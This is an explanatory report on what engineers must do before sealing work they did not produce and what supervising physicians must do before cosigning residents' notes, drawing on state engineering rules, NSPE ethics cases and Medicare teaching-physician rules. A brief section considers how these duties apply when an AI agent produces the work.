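# Responsible charge and cosignature: what professionals must do before signing work they did not produce

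## Why professionals sign for work done by others

Engineers and doctors often sign work they did not produce. Licensed engineers certify drawings prepared by drafters and junior engineers, and senior physicians countersign hospital notes written by doctors in training. American engineering law requires an engineer to have had responsible charge of the work before certifying it, which means direct control and personal supervision. In medicine, the supervising clinician usually adds a cosignature, a second signature on an order or note that someone else wrote. In both fields, the producer is the person or system that did the work, and the signer is the professional who puts their name to it and answers for it.

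Professionals sign for work done by others because licensed people are scarce and expensive, much of the work in a design office needs no licence, and young doctors learn to treat patients by treating them. Someone still has to take responsibility for the result, because the people who depend on it can seldom judge it for themselves.

### What a licence vouches for

A professional licence is a state's permission to practise, which a board grants to a person who has shown the required education, experience and examination results. Wyoming passed the first licensing law for engineers in 1907, and every state now has one. The state engineering boards act together through the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), which publishes the *Model Law* (2023), a template statute for states to adopt or adapt. Under the *Model Law*, practising engineering is a privilege that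 rests on the individual's own qualifications, and the holder cannot transfer the licence. According to the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), the usual route to a licence is an accredited four-year degree, an examination on fundamentals, four years of work under a licensed engineer, and a second examination on practice. NSPE says a licence marks someone who has passed "at least a minimum screen of competence".

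The U.S. Supreme Court gave a classic justification for licensing in *Dent v. West Virginia* (1889). Justice Field wrote that anyone may need a physician but "comparatively few can judge of the qualifications of learning and skill" a physician has, so patients must rely on a licence from an authority that can judge. Dent had practised medicine since 1876. An 1882 state law required him to hold a certificate from the Board of Health, which refused him one because it did not regard his college as reputable, and a trial court fined him fifty dollars for practising without it. He argued that the state had taken his profession, a kind of property, without due process of law, but the Court disagreed.

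That argument applies to a physician who treats his own patient. It does not by itself apply to a drawing by an unlicensed drafter or a note by a trainee, because a licence covers only the person who holds it. The signature has to provide the assurance for work done by others. An engineer's seal is a stamp bearing the engineer's name, licence number and state, which with a signature and date certifies a document to those who rely on it. Under the Texas Administrative Code's *Sealing Procedures*, its purpose is to assure the user that the named engineer performed or directly supervised the work, and to identify the scope of that engineer's part. The building official, the contractor and later tenants may never see a calculation, so the assurance they get from the seal depends on what the engineer did before applying it.

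An engineer who seals building plans gives assurance about how the work was done, not that the building will be perfect. Under the Alabama State Board of Registration for Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors' *Definitions* (2025), a certification represents that the engineer performed the services in accordance with commonly accepted procedures, and it "is not a guaranty or warranty". The client may, however, reasonably presume that the engineer he hired is the one providing the service. A seal that misrepresents how the work was done therefore breaks the rule even if the design is sound, while a design failure does not necessarily mean that the engineer broke it.

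### Three working relations

When an engineer designs the steel frame of a small office block, junior engineers may run the load calculations and drafters turn them into sheets. The engineer settles the layout at the start, changes some of the connections halfway through, then reviews and seals the final set. This makes them the engineer of record, the person whose seal is on the final design and who answers for it. The drafters can't certify the sheets themselves because they have no licence. This arrangement becomes difficult when one person seals a large volume of work. In *Responsible Charge an Essential Concept for Design Professionals*, O'Beirne (2024) recalled the principal of an architecture firm who reported sealing the deliverables of five to ten projects a week. At ten projects, a forty-hour week allows four hours for each, with no time for anything else. O'Beirne, himself a licensed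 engineer, found it hard to see how one person could properly take charge of work at that pace.

A resident is a doctor in specialty training who treats patients under the supervision of a teaching physician, whom hospitals usually call the attending. The teaching physician is fully qualified and may bill for the service under certain conditions. For example, a resident might admit a man with pneumonia at two in the morning, examine him, order antibiotics and write the admission note. Later that morning the teaching physician sees the patient, agrees with the plan, adds a few lines and signs. Unlike the drafter, the resident is training to do the signer's job. New York Medical College's *GME Policy on Supervision of Residents* (2024) places residency between professional school and autonomous practice.

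Supervisors therefore reduce their oversight step by step as the resident shows competence, a practice known as graded supervision. Surgeons in veterans' hospitals record the level of oversight using letter codes, which are defined in the U.S. Department of Veterans Affairs' 2015 reference card, *Resident Supervision*. Under code A, the attending does the operation. Under B, the attending is scrubbed in while the resident performs major portions. Under C, the attending watches and directs from within the room, and under D, the attending is somewhere in the operating suite and immediately available.

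A nurse practitioner is a nurse with advanced training who diagnoses, treats and prescribes under her own licence. Some US states nonetheless require a collaborative practice agreement, a contract under which a physician oversees her practice or her prescribing. For example, a nurse practitioner at a rural clinic might change a patient's blood-pressure drug, and a collaborating physician forty miles away might read the chart in a batch at the end of the month, when the patient has already taken the new drug for weeks. The physician in this example is responsible for how the nurse practitioner practises more than for any single decision. Supervision is closer in hospitals. Under Ohio State University's *Order writing privileges*, attending staff are responsible for all patient care, and another licensed professional may cover for them only under supervision.

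### Four things one signature may assert

The simplest claim a signer can make is "I wrote this", and it is the one readers of a signed document are most likely to assume. In the three relations above, it is mostly false. The Model Law lets engineers seal documents they prepared and documents others prepared under their responsible charge, and the seal looks the same on both.

"I directed this" means that the signer controlled the work while it was under way. The signer chose the approach, made the judgment calls, and could change the outcome. Responsible charge requires the signer to assert this, though the exact test varies by state.

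"I checked this" means that the signer read the finished work and found it acceptable. On the Veterans Affairs card, a cosignature implies that the attending has reviewed the resident's entry and, unless an addendum states otherwise, agrees with it. That is enough to document supervision at a return clinic visit, but at a patient's first visit the record must show more of what the attending did. NSPE sets a stricter standard for engineers, holding that reviewing drawings after their preparation, without involvement in the design, does not amount to responsible charge. Not every jurisdiction has agreed. O'Beirne cites a Maryland appeals court that in 1997 read the state's architects act to let an architect stamp a document that he had reviewed and approved, without supervising every aspect of it. A Maryland architect could therefore honestly stamp a drawing after checking it, while an engineer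 elsewhere would have needed to direct the work.

A professional who signs for others' work agrees to answer for it and accepts the consequences. Texas engineers take full professional responsibility for work when they seal it. The University of Toledo calls it a "cardinal principle" that the attending physician who supervises a resident has overall responsibility for each patient's treatment. In Alabama, an engineer who signs a sealed document certifies both responsibility for the work product and competence in its subject, according to a statute reproduced by the law firm Baker Donelson. Engineers need that competence to direct or check the work.

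A signature can assert that the signer wrote, directed or checked the work, or that he will answer for it. The first three are claims about past events, which a time sheet, an email trail or a witness can disprove. The last is a promise, and a signer can make it sincerely for drawings he has never opened. This makes plan stamping possible. Plan stamping means sealing a document that the engineer neither prepared nor supervised, and it is a disciplinary offence. A plan stamper may be willing to pay if the beam fails, but he still commits the offence by letting the public believe that an engineer directed the design.

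One way to make clear what a signature means is to require an attestation, in which the signer states what he or she did. Older guidance from UT Health San Antonio forbids residents to cosign a medical student's note without comment. It suggests they state instead that they have read and edited the note, have examined the patient independently, and agree with the assessment and plan. A reader could check each of those claims against the record, whereas a bare signature doesn't show which of them the signer meant to make.

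### Who attaches consequences to a signature

The *Resident Supervision Guideline* of the Yukon-Kuskokwim Health Corporation, a health provider in Alaska, lists four sources of requirements for the attending physician's documentation. They include the state licensing board, the institution and Medicare (the federal insurance programme for older people), and each has different requirements. Across engineering and medicine, the four most important sources of obligation are licensing rules, conditions of payment, hospital policies and the duty of care imposed by courts.

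A licensing rule binds the licence holder, and a board enforces it. Under the Model Law, a board may punish an engineer for plan stamping with a reprimand, fine, probation, suspension or loss of the licence, and it need not show that anyone was harmed. Penalties can be light. In the table of sanctions published by the Texas Secretary of State, sealing work the engineer neither performed nor directly supervised carries a reprimand and $1,500, while falsifying continuing-education records carries a two-year suspension and $2,500. Licensing rules may not cover a resident's note. YKHC tells its physicians that the state board has no specific documentation requirements as long as the resident is on an approved rotation.

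Conditions of payment, by contrast, determine whether a professional is paid. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, generally pays a teaching physician for a resident's service only if the physician was present for its key parts, with some exceptions. Under CMS's *Guidelines for Teaching Physicians, Interns & Residents* (2024), a note made up only of stored, pre-written text does not prove that the physician was present. A physician who fails the condition has no claim to the fee, even if the care was excellent, and meeting the condition does not help a patient who suffered from bad care.

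Hospitals enforce their own policies and, as a last resort, can withdraw a doctor's permission to practise there. Inova Fairfax Medical Campus' *Institutional Policy on Order Writing and Requirements for Attending Co-Signature* (2007) requires the attending's cosignature on five kinds of resident document: histories and physical examinations, discharge or death summaries, consultations, procedure notes and operative reports. YKHC prefers to have an attending cosign every note, less to check the work than to make sure staff can find someone who still works there if a test result comes back six weeks later.

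A duty of care is the legal obligation to take reasonable care towards people whom one's work may injure. Courts enforce it after an injury by awarding damages. The usual standard, which the Alabama State Board of Registration for Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors also adopts, is the care and skill that members of the profession ordinarily use in similar circumstances at the same time and place. A signature is evidence in such a case but seldom settles it. InsuranceNewsNet's *Resident Physician Interface in Medical Malpractice*, a trade article, gives the example of a radiology resident who misreads an evening scan for an emergency physician, with no supervising radiologist on site, and the patient is harmed. Who is liable, and for how much, depends on what each of the three doctors did or should have done, regardless of who signed.

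For engineers, these obligations fall on the individual as well as the employer. O'Beirne points out that the firm collects the profit while the person who seals the work bears personal professional liability, potentially to members of the public as well as the client. The firm can pay for that person's lawyer, but the licensing board can still discipline them.

### An AI agent as the producer

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task of many steps, with little direction between steps. Its user may set a goal in the morning and receive a finished set of calculations or a drafted treatment plan that afternoon. Before anyone acts on such work, an organisation may want a sign-off, which is a named person's approval to use the work or go ahead with an action. Engineering boards have started to consider cases where software produces the work. NCEES (2025) reported that its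 council had adopted a position statement on the responsible use of AI in engineering and surveying.

Of the four assertions, a person who signs for an agent's work cannot truthfully make "I wrote this", but anyone with a licence, a job or money to lose can make "I will answer for this". The other two may be false. The signer may not have directed the work if the agent made the intermediate decisions alone. The signer may not have checked it properly either, because the output may be too long to read in the time available and its faults may not resemble those in a drafter's or a resident's work.

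Five kinds of evidence bear on this question. Disciplinary and court records show what empty signing looks like when a board or plaintiff discovers it, and what happens to the signer. They do not show how common it is, because a careless stamp on a sound building rarely draws a complaint. Accident investigations examine single cases in more depth and can trace a fault from the producer past the signer, but they happen only after a failure, so they leave out the cases where signing worked. Controlled experiments are the best evidence of cause and effect because researchers change the supervision or the checking and hold everything else constant, but the tasks are usually smaller and shorter than those in real practice. Observational studies follow states that have changed their laws and workplaces that record what supervisors do. They can reveal whether a signing requirement makes a difference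 at scale, though places that change their rules may also differ in other ways. The first rules and court cases on AI output are few and recent, and they are better evidence of what boards and judges expect from a signer than of whether a signer can meet those expectations.

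## What the engineering rules require before a seal

Each state writes its own engineering law, so an engineer who works in two states may have to meet two different tests before sealing a drawing. Many of those tests build on the NCEES Model Law, which defines responsible charge only as direct control and personal supervision. It does not specify how much of a calculation the engineer must rework, whether a video call counts as supervision, or whether carefully reading the finished drawings is enough. State boards and legislatures have answered those questions in their own rules, not always in the same way.

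### Four conditions in the model regulations

NCEES's *Model Rules* (2022) are template regulations for putting the Model Law into practice, and they have force only where a state board adopts them. Most member boards have voted to call the two texts the gold standard for licensing. Under the Model Rules, an engineer has had responsible charge of a document only if four conditions are met and the engineer has documented them. The client must have brought the request to the engineer or to someone in the engineer's firm. The engineer must have supervised the document's preparation and contributed to it before it was complete. The engineer must have reviewed the final version. The engineer must also have had the authority to make any necessary changes to that version, and must have made them. The conditions are the same whether the staff work locally or remotely.

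A contractor might pay a drafting service to draw a warehouse and then look for an engineer to seal the sheets. The engineer fails the condition about the client, however well he reviews the plans, because the contractor asked the drafting service to prepare them. He also fails the condition on input, because the plans were complete before he saw them.

Under the Model Rules, engineers must seal, sign and date the final plans, specifications, reports and calculations they present to a client or public agency. A working drawing can go out unsealed if it is marked in large bold letters as preliminary and not for construction. Anyone who later revises a sealed document must describe and date the revision, and if the original engineer did not make it, the engineer in responsible charge of the revision must seal it. A digital signature must stay under its owner's sole control and become invalid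 if any data in the document changes. An office manager who signs with an engineer's password therefore breaks the rule, even if the engineer has checked every sheet.

### Approving decisions before they take effect

The Florida Administrative Code's *61G15-18.011 Definitions* defines responsible charge as the degree of control an engineer must keep over engineering decisions made personally or by people working under the engineer. When a decision could affect public health, safety or welfare, the engineer of record must consider the alternatives and either make the decision personally or review and approve it "prior to their implementation". These decisions include which design options to investigate, which standards, methods and materials to use, how to test materials or finished works, and how to operate and maintain the works. The engineer need not be present but must be available within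 a reasonable time by email, video or similar means.

Florida engineers must also evaluate recommendations from others before using them in their work, and consider the qualifications of the people who made them. Even when a standard detail comes from an authoritative manual or is required in state transportation department documents, the engineer must analyze it enough to be satisfied that it suits the job.

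The rule requires the engineer to judge recommendations before they are incorporated into the work and to be able to review the design at any time during its development. The engineer therefore probably cannot wait for the finished drawings and approve everything in them at once, even though "implementation" could be read to mean the point when a contractor builds from them. For example, a junior engineer who proposes bolted connections in place of welded ones should get an answer before anyone details the frame around them. These duties remain current as far as the published amendments show. A later amendment concerned the editions of the building and fire codes, according to Ezekiel Enterprises' continuing-education course *Florida-Laws & Rules for Professional Engineers*.

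Under Florida's rules, even a senior manager with forty engineers below her is in responsible charge only of the work on which she exercises independent engineering judgment, and the term does not refer to financial liability. The Alabama State Board of Registration for Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors does include legal responsibility in its definition, but it also requires the engineer to have made decisions on technical matters of policy and design, and to have exercised professional judgment in all the engineering matters that the documents embody.

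Supervision also allows unlicensed staff to do engineering work legally. Under the Florida Statutes' *Chapter 471 Engineering* (2024), a firm's employees need no licence if they are subordinates of a licensed person in responsible charge. On a plain reading, a drafter whose supervising engineer never supervises loses that exemption, so the firm has both an unlicensed person practising engineering and an engineer misusing a seal.

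### Answering questions about the work

A board that investigates a seal months or years later cannot observe the design work. Several boards therefore test whether the engineer can answer questions about the decisions behind the document.

The California Code of Regulations' *Responsible Charge* specifies that anyone questioning the engineer must be competent in the field and licensed by the board in the relevant branch of engineering. They might ask about design criteria, methods of analysis, the choice of materials, the economics of other solutions, or environmental considerations. The engineer doesn't have to defend the decisions as if in a dispute, only to show that he "made, or reviewed and approved" them and knew the project well enough to do so. Florida's version is close to California's, but the answers must also leave little doubt about the engineer's involvement in the work.

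Montana's board has adopted both the question test and the duty to approve decisions in advance. The Administrative Rules of Montana's *Standards of Responsible Charge for Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors* require an engineer to make or approve decisions before they are implemented "whenever technical decisions are made". That is broader than Florida's duty, which covers decisions that could affect the public. In Montana's question test, the questions come from "equally qualified professionals".

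Montana is even stricter with land surveyors. An engineer may approve a decision that someone else proposed, but a surveyor must personally make the decisions and either be physically present or have verifiable evidence of personal knowledge of the work. The board's rule gives no reason for the difference. One plausible reason is that much of a surveyor's evidence is in the field, and a technician's notes may not convey a marker in the ground or an old fence line.

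The question test would probably catch an engineer who never opened the drawings, but it is less likely to catch one who joined late and read carefully. After a week with a finished set of plans, that engineer could explain the loads and the method of analysis quite well. They would have more trouble explaining the options the designers rejected, since final drawings rarely record them. The question test therefore works best alongside a duty to take part before the design is finished.

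### Authority over work in progress, and over whom

North Carolina's board combines these duties in one rule, which the legal publisher Justia reproduces online. An engineer in responsible charge must have full professional knowledge of the work and control over it, with the authority to change, reject or accept it, and must use that authority during the design as well as at the end. The engineer must also know the work's scope, needs and limitations, be able to answer questions about the engineering decisions, and accept full responsibility. If there is any doubt, engineers must prove their responsible charge, and they must keep the records, calculations and drawings needed to do so.

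The rule requires engineers to exercise their authority as well as have it. Most heads of engineering departments could reject a subordinate's drawing, but under this rule that power is not enough unless they used it by examining the work and communicating with the people doing it as the design developed.

This version took effect on 1 May 2024. The board's lawyer, Tripp, explained in *Board Amends Rule Expanding Scope of Responsible Charge* that a licensee could previously exercise responsible charge only over an employee. The old rule's definition of control required the licensee or an employee to carry out all client contacts, provide financial control and oversee employee training, as well as supervise the research, planning and design. The amendment removed the word "employee", so a North Carolina engineer can now seal work by a subcontractor or other outsider, provided the engineer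 meets the duties of knowledge and control.

Employment had served as a rough proxy for control, since an employer usually knows its employees and can tell them what to do. It was a poor proxy in large firms, where an engineer might never speak to a drafter who worked for the same employer. According to Tripp, the change increased the engineer's responsibilities, and licensees can no longer satisfy the rule by hiring employees without supervising them adequately. The change also made compliance harder to verify. Payroll records show whether a drafter is an employee, but checking whether an engineer directed a subcontractor in another city requires correspondence, marked-up drawings and meeting notes, so engineers must keep records.

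The board's papers on the amendment, in NCBELS's *21 NCAC 56 .0701* (2023), also include a passage that let an engineer contract out research such as title searches and soil testing to an unlicensed person, if that person was qualified and the engineer reviewed the work. Justia's copy of the rule has no such passage, so those tasks now appear to come under the general duties. Ethics slides for 2026 on the website of NCDOT, the state's transportation department, still cover the duties of knowledge, authority and answering questions.

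Tripp also recommends an older set of ten questions that Stacey Smith, a former board member, published in 2016. Engineers are to ask themselves whether they set the criteria for the work, can require changes, and took part from start to finish. Some of the questions go further than the rule, such as whether the engineer spent enough time during the work to understand its details, knows the abilities and methods of the people doing it, and trained them. Florida has a binding duty of this kind. Engineers there must personally know the staff's technical abilities and be satisfied that those abilities are sufficient, which they can hardly learn from the finished product alone.

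### The chief engineer who could not check everything

The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) does not accept a review of finished drawings as responsible charge. It expects the engineer to be "actively engaged in the engineering process, from conception to completion". Licensing boards are free to disagree. The society's Board of Ethical Review, which applies the NSPE code of ethics to short anonymous cases, has spent decades working out what this position means in a busy office.

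The panel considered this question as early as 1964, in a case it later described in NSPE's *Equipment Design Certification*. A state health department had a policy that when the district sanitary engineer was away, his assistant should review plans and sign the district engineer's name, even though the district engineer had not seen them. The panel accepted that an engineer may sign for subordinates' work that he knows and has checked, but said that when the assistant reviewed the plans alone, only the assistant should sign.

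NSPE's *Signing and Sealing Plans Not Prepared by Engineer* (Case 86-2) concerned the chief engineer of a large firm. He sealed some plans by registered engineers who did not seal their own work, and at times plans by unlicensed graduate engineers. He helped to establish the concept and the design requirements, reviewed elements of the design as it progressed, and answered technical questions. But so many projects were under way at once that he found it impossible to check the designs in detail. He thought sealing the plans was ethical and legal because he had confidence in the people he had hired.

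The panel concluded that it was unethical for the chief engineer to seal plans that he had not prepared, or had not checked and reviewed in detail. It suggested that the definitions of "direction" and "control" in a 1981 dictionary, taken together, would require an engineer to perform every task in preparing the drawings. But it also called the chief engineer's managing role crucial to a large firm. To resolve this, it said that each licensed engineer should seal the segment he or she prepared, and that a registered engineer who directly supervises the unlicensed staff should seal theirs.

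NSPE's position on responsible charge is that reviewing finished drawings is not enough, because the reviewer was not involved from the outset. The case shows that involvement alone is not enough either. The chief engineer took part in the design from the outset but did not check the result in detail. Like the architect in O'Beirne's account who sealed five to ten projects a week, he had more projects than he had time to examine.

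Many engineers objected that the opinion in case 86-2 would put ordinary practice in breach of the code, and NSPE's panel softened it in case 90-6. In that case, one engineer sealed documents he had prepared using computer-aided design and drafting, and another sealed documents that others had prepared the same way under his direction and control. The panel found both ethical. It also said that if it were deciding case 86-2 again, it would not find it unethical to seal plans that others had prepared, as long as the engineer had checked and reviewed them "in some detail". It reasoned that the code must not impose an impossible standard.

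The panel called this a clarification, not a reversal, which is largely right on the facts of the earlier case. The opinion removed the suggestion that an engineer must do all the work personally, but it kept the duty to check the work, which the chief engineer had found impossible. He would have met that duty only if his progress reviews amounted to a check "in some detail", and the panel did not say whether they did.

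The panel in Case 90-6 also gave an early warning about relying on software. It worried that an engineer might adopt a solution from a system "which the engineer has neither prepared nor fully understands", because the system had worked well before. Such an engineer would be trusting the producer instead of examining the work, much as the chief engineer had done with his staff.

In a later opinion, an NSPE panel found it ethical for an engineer to certify that evaluations of fuel-company sites followed engineering principles, even though no professional engineer had visited the sites, provided that he reviewed the material carefully and in detail. Technicians under his supervision had visited the sites, made the observations, taken samples and photographs, and drafted preliminary reports. They gathered this evidence under procedures that his firm had established, so he was involved before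 the final review.

NSPE's *Responsible Charge and Sealing Drawings* (2021), on case 20-02, deals with the opposite arrangement, in which the person who prepared the drawings could not seal them. A public agency chose the repair method for each length of its underground utility lines, and a consulting firm turned those choices into drawings. The firm's engineer was qualified to do the design, and he directed and reviewed the drafting. When the agency asked him to seal the drawings, NSPE's panel held that doing so would be unethical, because he had made none of the engineering decisions. The agency had also withheld the data on the pipes' condition, so he could not have verified its choices. The panel suggested that the agency's own engineers seal the drawings.

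In that opinion, the panel restated the earlier cases as requiring the engineer both to direct the design and then to review the drawings in detail. An engineer who has done both may not withhold the seal without good reason. In case 96-3, NSPE's *Refusing to Sign/Seal Construction*, the panel found it unethical for an engineer with direct control of the work to refuse to seal the documents, although he could ethically ask for more pay.

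### Taking over finished work

Some legislatures let an engineer seal finished work after reviewing it, which NSPE's position would not allow. For example, Utah's statute on seals, which CounselStack reproduces, lets an engineer seal plans that another licensed engineer or architect prepared, in Utah or any other state, after "a thorough review of all work" for compliance with the law and the standards of the profession. The engineer must make any necessary corrections before submitting the plans to a building official or giving them to the client as final. The statute does not require the engineer to have taken part in the design.

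For most work under this route, the first producer has to hold a licence. But Utah also lets a licensee seal plans prepared by "a person exempt from licensure" after a thorough review. Lacking a licence is not enough to qualify, because exemptions cover categories of people that a legislature has named. Florida's exemptions, for example, include staff of regulated utilities and employees who design their company's own manufactured products. For employees, subordinates and drafters outside these routes, Utah requires supervision by a licensee, though a principal of the firm may seal the work if he or she assumes responsibility for it. Land surveyors in Utah have no review route and may seal only their own work or work done under a surveyor's supervision.

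Other states let an engineer take over a design that another engineer began or completed, but they require much more than review. North Carolina allows this "successor licensee" to assume responsible charge when the original licensee is unavailable to complete the work, or when an engineer licensed elsewhere has already signed and sealed the design. In both cases, a licensed engineer came before the successor. The successor has the same duties as an engineer who delegates to staff, including authority over the work in progress. A finished design has no work in progress, so the natural way to comply is to reopen it and go through the decisions again.

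The Model Rules require a successor to perform all the professional services, including developing a complete design file with criteria, calculations and code research, and making any necessary changes. The successor can keep the existing drawings if they accurately reflect his or her own work. The successor bears the burden of proving that these requirements are met.

Florida's board requires a successor engineer to keep documents showing that he or she has "rethought and reworked the entire design process". The Florida Administrative Code's *Procedures for a Successor Professional Engineer Adopting As Their Own the Work* applies this requirement to plans that another engineer has already sealed. The successor must provide records of his or her calculations, site visits and research on demand. The successor must also notify the original engineer before sealing the plans, and replace the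 original seal, signature and title block, the panel on a drawing that identifies the engineer or firm. Ordinary reliance on another professional's work does not count as taking it over. For example, a structural engineer who designs foundations from a sealed soil report does not have to redo the borings, because the report supports the design but is not part of the structural engineer's own product.

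California's successor rule applies when a project's original engineer is unavailable or when an engineer adapts an earlier design to a specific site. The successor must exercise the same control and pass the same question test as any engineer in responsible charge. The original engineer generally remains responsible for the design too. An engineer who only modifies someone else's project has to be in responsible charge of just the modification and the part of the project it affects.

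A Wisconsin professional can file plans prepared by someone else by attaching a separate certificate with a date, signature and seal (Wisconsin Legislature, 2025). The plans must come from an architect, engineer or registered interior designer with credentials in some US state, and must bear that person's seal. Readers can therefore see who prepared the plans, which a single seal from the second professional would hide. Alabama's chapter of definitions does not cover taking over another professional's work, but an engineer who applies a seal there signifies compliance with its demanding definition of responsible charge.

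The NSPE panel has recognised that practice varies. In its equipment case, a state filing listed an electrical specialist as the design professional for a machine with mechanical and structural parts. The building manager who had followed the project had never heard of him. The panel declined to decide whether he had been in responsible charge, and noted that some boards allow engineers to seal documents that they have "critically examined and evaluated". The panel also cited an earlier case in which an engineer had sealed an alarm manufacturer's drawings along with his own design for connecting the alarm to a building's speakers. It thought he should have sealed only his own design and asked the manufacturer to have another engineer seal the rest.

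Even a thorough review may not make it ethical to take over another engineer's plans. In NSPE's *Signing & Sealing Another Engineer's Plan*, an engineer reviewed and resealed plans for a commercial building after the land changed hands, although he knew that nobody had paid the original engineer. The panel did not question the quality of his review, but it condemned his conduct because he had not obtained the original engineer's consent, credited him or paid him.

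None of these takeover provisions names software as the first producer. Most of them depend on an earlier licensee who passed the examinations, made the decisions, and can lose a licence over them, so the reviewer provides a second layer of assurance. An AI agent holds no licence, and treating it as "a person exempt from licensure" under Utah's wording would be a stretch. An engineer who receives a finished design from an agent would therefore have trouble relying on review alone, and would more likely have to show that he or she directed the work or prepared it using the agent as a tool.

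### What must be true before, during and after the work

The checklist below combines duties from several jurisdictions, so a given engineer may not owe all of them. An engineer who cannot satisfy the items that apply during the work will usually have to examine the design in detail and rework it, or decline to seal it. In most places, sealing it anyway would be plan stamping.

| Stage | What must be true | Where the duty appears |
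|---|---|---|
| Before | The engineer is competent in the technical field. | NCEES |
| Before | The client brought the request to the engineer or the engineer's firm. | NCEES |
| Before | The engineer knows the scope of the work, its needs and its limitations. | Tripp, on North Carolina |
| Before | The engineer knows what the people doing the work can do, and is satisfied that it is enough. | Florida Administrative Code |
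| During | The engineer makes each engineering decision or approves it before its implementation, and considers the alternatives. | Florida Administrative Code, for decisions that could affect the public; Administrative Rules of Montana, for technical decisions |
| During | The engineer judges recommendations before they go into the design. | Florida Administrative Code; Administrative Rules of Montana |
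| During | The engineer can change or reject work in progress, and exercises that authority. | Tripp, on North Carolina |
| During | The staff can reach the engineer within a reasonable time. | Florida Administrative Code; Administrative Rules of Montana |
| After | The engineer has reviewed the final documents and made any necessary changes. | NCEES |
| After | The engineer can answer a qualified peer's questions about the decisions. | California Code of Regulations; Administrative Rules of Montana |
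| After | The engineer has records that show the supervision took place. | NCEES; Tripp, on North Carolina |
| After | The engineer seals only the parts that he or she had in responsible charge, and keeps sole control of any digital signature. | NCEES |
| After | The engineer accepts full responsibility for the work. | Tripp, on North Carolina; Alabama State Board of Registration for Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors |

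## What the medical rules require of a cosigner

Medicine has no single act equivalent to applying an engineer's seal. A physician may cosign a resident's note to support a bill, follow hospital policy or comply with state law, and what the physician must do beforehand depends on the purpose. Medicare pays the teaching physician's fee only if that physician took part in the treatment, usually in person. Under the federal standards for hospitals, a resident's order often needs only the resident's signature. The same cosigned note can therefore meet the hospital's requirements without supporting a bill.

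### Presence during the key portion

Section 415.172 of Title 42 of the federal regulations makes the teaching physician's fee depend on the physician's presence during the "key portion" of the service. Medicare pays the hospital separately for the resident's work, as part of the cost of training, so the physician's fee is for the physician's own part in the care.

Palmetto GBA's *Teaching Physicians*, guidance from a contractor that handles Medicare claims, defines "present" as being in the same room as the patient, or in the same curtained area if several patients share the room. "Key portion" is less strictly defined, because the teaching physician decides which parts of a service are key.

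The regulation limits that choice for some kinds of care. In surgery, the teaching physician must be present for all the critical portions and immediately available throughout, but may be absent while the resident opens and closes the surgical field. When a resident examines a patient through an endoscope, a tube with a camera, the physician must be present for the entire viewing. In an ordinary consultation, which Medicare calls an evaluation and management service, the physician must be physically present for the part that determines the level of the bill. Physicians bill for a few services by time, and CMS counts only the minutes when the teaching physician was present, so the physician must be there for 20 to 30 minutes to bill for a service of that length.

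A teaching physician can sometimes count as present without being in the room. Outside metropolitan areas, the physician can attend by live audio and video, and the record must then specify which portions the physician attended that way. Psychiatrists may observe through a one-way mirror. The AAMC, which represents American medical schools and teaching hospitals, reports that from 2026 CMS permanently allows virtual presence in all training locations when the resident treats the patient by telehealth.

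A teaching physician may review an X-ray or heart tracing after the resident has interpreted it, but must examine the image as well as the resident's report. CMS's *Teaching Physician Services* (2011), an update to the claims manual, barred payment when the physician only countersigned the resident's interpretation. The American College of Emergency Physicians' *Teaching Physician Guidelines FAQ* still gives the same advice. It adds that if the teaching physician's signature is the only one on an interpretation, Medicare assumes that physician did the reading personally.

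### What the record must show

Someone who reviews a claim a year later has little evidence besides the medical record, and for years CMS gave teaching physicians sample wording to use in it. Under the 2011 manual, these physicians had to document their own presence and their part in managing the patient. A resident's statement that the physician had been present was not sufficient.

CMS accepted the sample note "I saw and evaluated the patient", followed by agreement with the resident's findings and plan. It rejected "Seen and agree", and it rejected a legible countersignature on its own, because a reader could not determine from them whether the physician had been present, had evaluated the patient or had anything to do with the plan. A physician who did the required work could therefore have gone unpaid for writing too little. A physician who never entered the room could also have typed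 the longer sentence. One accepted sample would have been harder to fake, because the physician agreed with the resident's note except that the patient's heart murmur was now louder, and ordered an ultrasound of the heart.

CMS relaxed these requirements in *Documentation of Evaluation and Management Services of Teaching Physicians* (2019). The new wording, reproduced in *CMS policy update* by the billing-guidance publisher CodingIntel, allows notes by physicians, residents or nurses to demonstrate the teaching physician's presence. CMS also deleted all the sample notes. The physician must still sign and date the entry, and ACEP stresses that the change affects who may write the documentation, not what it must contain.

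The change spared physicians some typing, but its effect on the quality of the evidence depends on who writes the note. A nurse who records that the surgeon was in the room has no fee at stake, but a resident relies on the teaching physician for evaluations and may find it awkward to leave out the statement that the physician was present. Some practices kept the old attestations anyway, according to CodingIntel. ACEP offers a sample attestation in which the physician states that they personally saw the patient, performed the critical or key portions, and discussed the care with the resident.

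Physicians can store such a sentence as a macro, a command that inserts the same text each time. Palmetto GBA accepts a macro as the teaching physician's personal documentation if the physician adds it personally in a password-protected system. Either the resident or the physician must also write enough about that patient, on that date, to show that the care was medically necessary. If the resident does so, the physician's written contribution can be just the stored sentence.

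The wording of the stored sentence matters too. The University of Virginia's *Teaching Physician Documentation* (2024) gives physicians two stored phrases for what it calls "resident only" services. In one, the physician states that he or she provided general supervision and was available during the care. In the other, the physician states that he or she reviewed or discussed the resident's history, examination, assessment and plan, and agrees. A physician could truthfully insert either without having met the patient. The hospital's billing staff then check the patient's insurance to decide whether the service is billable. For surgery, the recommended attestation begins with a statement that the surgeon was present for the entire procedure.

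CMS also requires the code GC on claims for services that a resident performed in part under a teaching physician's direction, and the person who bills certifies that the conditions were met. A physician who cannot support the claim loses the fee, and false claims have led to settlements with the government.

### Four residents to one supervisor

Under the primary care exception in Section 415.174, a teaching physician in certain teaching clinics may bill for simpler visits that a resident conducts alone. The physician does not have to be present for the visit but must meet conditions on how they spend the session.

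The physician may direct no more than four residents at a time, must be close enough to be immediately available, and may have no other responsibilities while directing them. The physician must take responsibility for managing the patients, ensure that their care is appropriate, and document the extent of his or her own part in it. The physician must also review each visit with the resident, during or immediately after it, covering the patient's history, examination, diagnosis, tests and treatment.

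A resident must also have completed more than six months of training before seeing these patients without the physician in the room. Newer residents may be among the four, but CMS requires the physician to be physically present for the key parts of their visits. The patients must regard the clinic as their continuing source of care, so someone there will probably see them again. Since May 2023, the exception has not covered billing for the two highest levels of office visit. The clinic needs no prior approval, but it must attest in writing that it meets the conditions and keep records to prove it.

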